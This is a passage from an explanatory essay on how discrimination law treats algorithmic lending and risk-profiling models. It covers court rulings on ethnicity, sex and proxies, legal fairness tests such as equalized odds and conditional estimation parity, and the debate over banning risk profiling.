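By the same reasoning, the usual argument from accuracy counts against a lender, because the more the group improves the lender's decisions, the harder it is to deny that some people lost a loan because of it. Using the group sometimes improves a lender's scores without changing any loan decisions. The lender then passes the "but for" test, but has no need to use the group. Using the group raises the lender's profit only when the lender refuses people in one group whom it would have approved in the other.

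One weakness in the court's reasoning is that it treats any factor that changes the result as decisive. This leaves no cases for the third step, which the court describes as a separate test. Another court could require more than a "but for" connection before calling ethnicity decisive. It would then have to consider whether the benefits of using ethnicity were large enough to count as very weighty reasons.

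The Dutch State would have lost on that question too. It said that ethnicity could indicate someone's nationality or origin, but gave no evidence that it did. Nationality is a legal status, which officers normally can't tell from a person's skin colour. The State also gave no figures on how often officers were right or wrong when they relied on ethnicity. It said a pilot study showed that checks would become completely ineffective without information about migration patterns, but it did not submit the results. Even if officers did need that information, this would not show that they needed to use ethnicity.

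The court banned the Marechaussee from selecting people for these checks based wholly or partly on race. The claimants did not have to show that misuse was widespread, because using ethnicity was official policy. The court left open whether officers could consider ethnicity when trying to help possible victims of human trafficking. The ruling relies on a treaty provision that applies to public authorities, so it does not directly govern a private lender.

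### When the statistics are true

Women live longer than men on average, so their pensions cost more to provide. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power therefore required women to contribute almost 15% more than men to its pension plan. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court accepted the statistics but ruled that the department had violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment.

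The Court reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and that many women die younger than the average man. Such a woman would have taken home less pay throughout her career and received nothing in return. The Court also noted that statisticians could find differences in life expectancy between races, but Title VII would not allow employers to pay one race less because of them. The department objected that equal contributions made men subsidize women. The Court answered that in insurance, people at lower risk always subsidize people at higher risk.

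An EU directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let member states make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex mattered to the risk. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down this provision for exceptions because it had no time limit and could therefore have permanently defeated the directive's purpose. Since December 2012, insurers in the EU may not use sex to set an individual's premium. They can still use features that correlate with sex, such as the size of a car's engine, if these affect the risk in their own right.

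Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) point out in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* that the UK still lets financial firms use age to price risk. Both age and sex can predict insurance claims, so accuracy does not explain why the law treats them differently. Lawmakers and judges have decided which accurate predictions are acceptable for which purposes.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), however, the Wisconsin Supreme Court treated accuracy as a good reason to use sex. Eric Loomis argued that the judge who sentenced him had violated his right to due process by using a COMPAS report that took account of his sex. The court replied that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored sex would be less accurate for both. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in choosing the sentence, and required future reports to include warnings about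 the tool's limits.

The results differed partly because the legal claims did. The women in *Manhart* relied on a statute against sex discrimination, while Loomis made a due process claim, which helped the court treat accuracy as a benefit to defendants. He did not argue that the tool denied him equal protection. *Loomis* is therefore weak support for the idea that accuracy excuses unequal treatment by sex. It is even weaker support for unequal treatment by race, because US courts apply strict scrutiny to racial classifications and a less demanding test to those based on sex (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026, *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*).

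### How discrimination law reaches proxies

Most discrimination law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. In the UK, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Good intentions are not a defence, and for most characteristics direct discrimination cannot be justified. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The rule is lawful if it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. For example, a shop that requires all its staff to be tall so they can reach high shelves would need to show why providing a ladder would not be enough.

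A lender's use of a proxy can fall under the rules on direct or indirect discrimination, depending on how closely the proxy matches the protected characteristic. Sargeant and Magnusson explain that British courts treat an exact proxy as if it were the characteristic. Pregnancy is an exact proxy for being female, and so was reaching state pension age when that age was 60 for women and 65 for men. A feature that only correlates with a group falls under the rules on indirect discrimination.

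The table applies these rules to the scores from Scenarios I and II, assuming the group is a race. The results are likely but not settled law, because Sargeant and Magnusson knew of no reported UK judgment on a comparable algorithm.

| Score | Kind of discrimination at issue | Could the lender justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Record plus group | Direct | No |
| Record plus an exact proxy | Direct | No |
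| Record plus home language | Indirect | Only if language is a proportionate way to predict repayment |
| Wealth | Indirect | Probably, because wealth affects repayment |
| Record alone | Indirect | Probably, because the record reflects conduct |
| Wealth minus group | Direct | No, unless a narrow exception for positive action applies |

The legal results have little to do with equalized odds. A predictor that uses the record alone and one that uses wealth minus group both satisfy it, but only the second raises a problem of direct discrimination.

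American law similarly distinguishes between disparate treatment (intentional discrimination) and disparate impact (unequal effects), but it has no clear rule for what counts as a proxy. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, finds that courts have treated location and ancestry as proxies for race, but not pending criminal charges or hairstyles strongly associated with race. In some decisions, courts ask whether a feature is equivalent to race, while in others they look at the disparity it produces. Programmers who want to remove proxies therefore have little guidance from the courts on which features to remove.

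Courts and tribunals have reached different conclusions about decisions based on language. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), a prosecutor excluded Spanish-speaking jurors because, he said, he doubted they would accept the official interpreter's version of the evidence. The US Supreme Court accepted this reason as race-neutral, even though such a policy could exclude many Latinos. In the Svea Ekonomi case, the Finnish tribunal objected to scoring people by first language because this separated them along ethnic lines.

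The Finnish tribunal also rejected place of residence, because the company had no evidence that where someone lived was related to their ability to repay. It accepted that age might be relevant for young people with short credit histories. It ruled out sex because of the European ban that followed *Test-Achats*. Most importantly, it said that a lender must assess a person's creditworthiness by looking at their own income, assets and credit history, and cannot rely solely on how other people behave.

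Some disadvantages don't count as direct or indirect discrimination. A British lender may refuse someone for using an Android phone, because neither phone choice nor poverty is a protected characteristic. The applicant would have a claim only if the rule put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that AI can also create new categories of people that don't correlate with any protected group, and that most discrimination statutes would not protect the people in those categories.

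### A legal test for statistical models

Sargeant and Magnusson propose a test that judges a model by its estimation errors instead of its wrong decisions. A person's estimation error is the model's estimate minus their true chance of the outcome:

$$\varepsilon = \hat{p}(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x^{\text{true}})$$

Here x is what the lender knows, and x^true includes everything that really affects repayment. "Conditional estimation parity" requires the average error to be the same in every protected group, among people with the same legitimate features:

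$$E[\varepsilon \mid x_p, x_l] = E[\varepsilon \mid x_l]$$

The symbol x_p stands for the protected characteristic and x_l for the legitimate features. Income and debt are legitimate features for a lender because they affect repayment. Hair length isn't a legitimate feature, even if it correlates with repayment. A postcode could be legitimate for flood insurance but not for university admissions.

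This test allows real differences between groups. If the wealth score in Scenario II is accurate, its average error is zero in both groups, so it passes despite failing equalized odds. A lender that used the record alone in Scenario I would fail, because its estimate of 50% for people with a record of 0 would be 38 points too low in group +1 and 38 points too high in group −1.

Adding group membership to the model would correct these errors but might amount to direct discrimination. Sargeant and Magnusson instead propose that lenders look for further legitimate features that explain the difference and, if necessary, not use the model. Like equalized odds, this gives lenders a reason to collect better information, but it does not force error rates to match. They warn that imposing parity where real differences exist could harm a protected group and would probably be unlawful.

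The main difficulty is that nobody can observe a person's true chance of repaying. Sargeant and Magnusson suggest that judges can help by reasoning about which differences are real. In the Finnish case, they say, the tribunal concluded that there should be no legitimate difference in creditworthiness between the language groups. But ruling that a lender may not use a difference does not show that the difference is absent, so the test may mix a factual question with a moral one.

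### Is correcting for equalized odds lawful?

The correction for equalized odds depends on each applicant's group, so the people it disadvantages would have a strong complaint of direct discrimination. Sargeant and Magnusson quote UK Supreme Court judges who said that favouring a racial group is discrimination against everyone else, however good the motive. The UK has narrow exceptions for positive action, but they do not clearly cover a bank that sets a separate credit threshold for each race. European human rights law is more flexible. The Court of Appeal of The Hague noted that it does not prohibit treating groups differently to correct "factual inequalities".

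Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that many scholars have been too quick to call any use of race in designing a model discrimination under US law. If an employer finds that supervisors underrate black workers who are just as productive as others, it can remove those ratings from its data. White applicants may lose an advantage they had no right to. Kim also considers it lawful to collect more data on a minority group or to have a model predict a less biased outcome, because neither decides anyone's case by race.

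At the other extreme, a quota that selects the same percentage of people from each race would probably be unlawful, and Title VII specifically bans using different cut-offs by race on employment tests. Kim places many other uses of race at the time of prediction in a grey area. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for black ones. A model given defendants' race could account for this and become more accurate for both groups without consistently favouring either.

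Kim's argument also depends on which comparison courts use. Kim thinks it is better to ask what would have happened if the designer had never decided to use race than whether the model would have approved the applicant if a different race had been entered. In Scenario I, changing the group entered would change the prediction for 48% of applicants, while switching to a model that used only the record would change it for 16%. Real designers choose among many possible models, so Kim argues that rejected applicants often can't show that a model without race would have approved them.

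This defence works less well for correcting a finished predictor, because the original predictions show what would otherwise have happened. In the earlier example with two scores, the lender refused some group 1 applicants with the higher score at random. One of them could show that the original rule would have approved them, and that an applicant in group 0 with the same score was certain to get a loan. Separate thresholds based on race are also much closer to the mechanical use of race that Kim expects courts to reject.

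Kim wrote before the Supreme Court decided *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) and expected a ruling limited to higher education. The Court ended race-conscious admissions at public and private universities. It did not rule on algorithms, but it objected that Harvard's use of race counted against some applicants and relied on stereotypes. Critics could raise both objections to a score that uses race to predict repayment. They could also object that the equalized-odds correction counts against people because of their race.

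Banks and colleagues think later events have increased the risk for anyone who tries to reduce a racial gap. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), the Supreme Court limited when states may consider race in drawing electoral districts to protect minority voters, and directed attention to present-day intentional discrimination. Banks and colleagues imagine an employer that finds its screening model selects white applicants much more often than black ones, and retrains it to narrow the gap. White applicants could compare this to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Court ruled against New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion test after white candidates outscored black ones.

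But *Ricci* may not apply to most models. The firefighters had spent months studying for a test that the city had promised to use, whereas few people prepare for a lender's statistical model. Kim argues that organizations can therefore usually change their models for future applicants. *Callais* itself also did not change employment or housing law.

The US government has also been retreating from the rules that gave firms a reason to look for such gaps. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to avoid relying on disparate impact as far as possible. That December the Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal funds. In June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment were unconstitutional and that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending, does not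 ban disparate impact. These opinions do not bind the courts, and Banks and colleagues note that claims based on unequal effects remain possible under the federal employment and housing statutes.

Even where the rules still apply, satisfying equalized odds may not protect a firm. Under the traditional "four-fifths" guideline in American employment law, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's is a warning sign. In Scenario I, group −1's approval rate is 9% of group +1's under the optimal rule. The equalized-odds correction raises this to 32%, still far below 80%. If a hiring model had these rates, its user would need to show a good reason for the gap, and could still lose if a suitable alternative had a smaller gap. Banks and colleagues point out that the law gives little guidance on how to choose between selection rates, error rates and calibration when a firm can't equalize them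 all.

A US lender concerned about unequal error rates therefore takes less legal risk by improving its records or removing an unreliable feature than by setting different thresholds by race. Using race to train a model but not to make decisions may be safer than separate thresholds, but Kim thinks its legality is uncertain if the training automatically pushes the results toward a racial target.

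### Should governments ban risk profiling?

In *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026), Amnesty International calls for a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. The ban would cover systems that estimate how likely individuals or groups are to break a rule and expose those with high scores to checks, fines or arrest. Investigators could still act on concrete evidence about a person's conduct. Amnesty would allow profiling in other areas, with safeguards such as transparency and a right to redress.

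Amnesty's proposed ban goes much further than the AI Act, which bans only some crime predictions, and the Hague ruling, which took race out of one kind of selection but let officers keep using travel routes and behaviour. Amnesty argues that removing sensitive traits does not solve the problem, because past records of crime and fraud reflect where officials chose to look, and predictions based on them tend to send investigators back to the same people. It also argues that there is little published evidence that these systems work, and that they can lead to wrongful accusations, debt, eviction and deportation. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* reports that Sweden suspended one system in November 2025 after investigations found that it disproportionately and wrongly flagged marginalized groups for benefit fraud.

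Supporters of risk profiling say that it makes decisions more consistent and helps governments use limited resources well. If it were banned, officials might find less fraud or investigate more innocent people. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 benefit recipients are committing fraud, and officials can investigate 500 people. If they choose at random, they find about 10 cases. If they use a model and 10% of the people it flags are committing fraud, they find 50 cases and investigate 450 innocent people. To find 50 cases at random, they would have to investigate about 2,450 innocent people.

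But if 300 of the 450 innocent people belong to a minority of 2,000, officials would wrongly investigate 15% of that minority and about 2% of everyone else. With 500 random checks, they would wrongly investigate about 5% of each group. Anyone defending the model has to explain why finding 40 more cases of fraud justifies placing so much of the burden on one group.

The example assumes that the model works, but the Amnesty International report says that governments cannot reliably measure a person's risk of committing crime or fraud, and cites researchers who call such predictions pseudoscience. This criticism seems too strong to apply to every kind of risk score. In ProPublica's data, the defendants whom COMPAS flagged were rearrested almost twice as often as the others, so the score predicted arrests to some extent, although it was often wrong about individuals.

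Banning scores would not by itself stop officials from profiling people in the everyday sense. Dutch border officers selected travellers themselves, and their judgments could be as unfair as a computer's. They could also be harder to check, whereas journalists could measure COMPAS's error rates because its scores were on record. A government could instead ban the use of protected traits and close proxies, and require agencies to publish how many people they wrongly investigate in each group. Amnesty would probably consider this inadequate, because a model that uses only poverty, neighbourhood and past investigations could still single out the same people.
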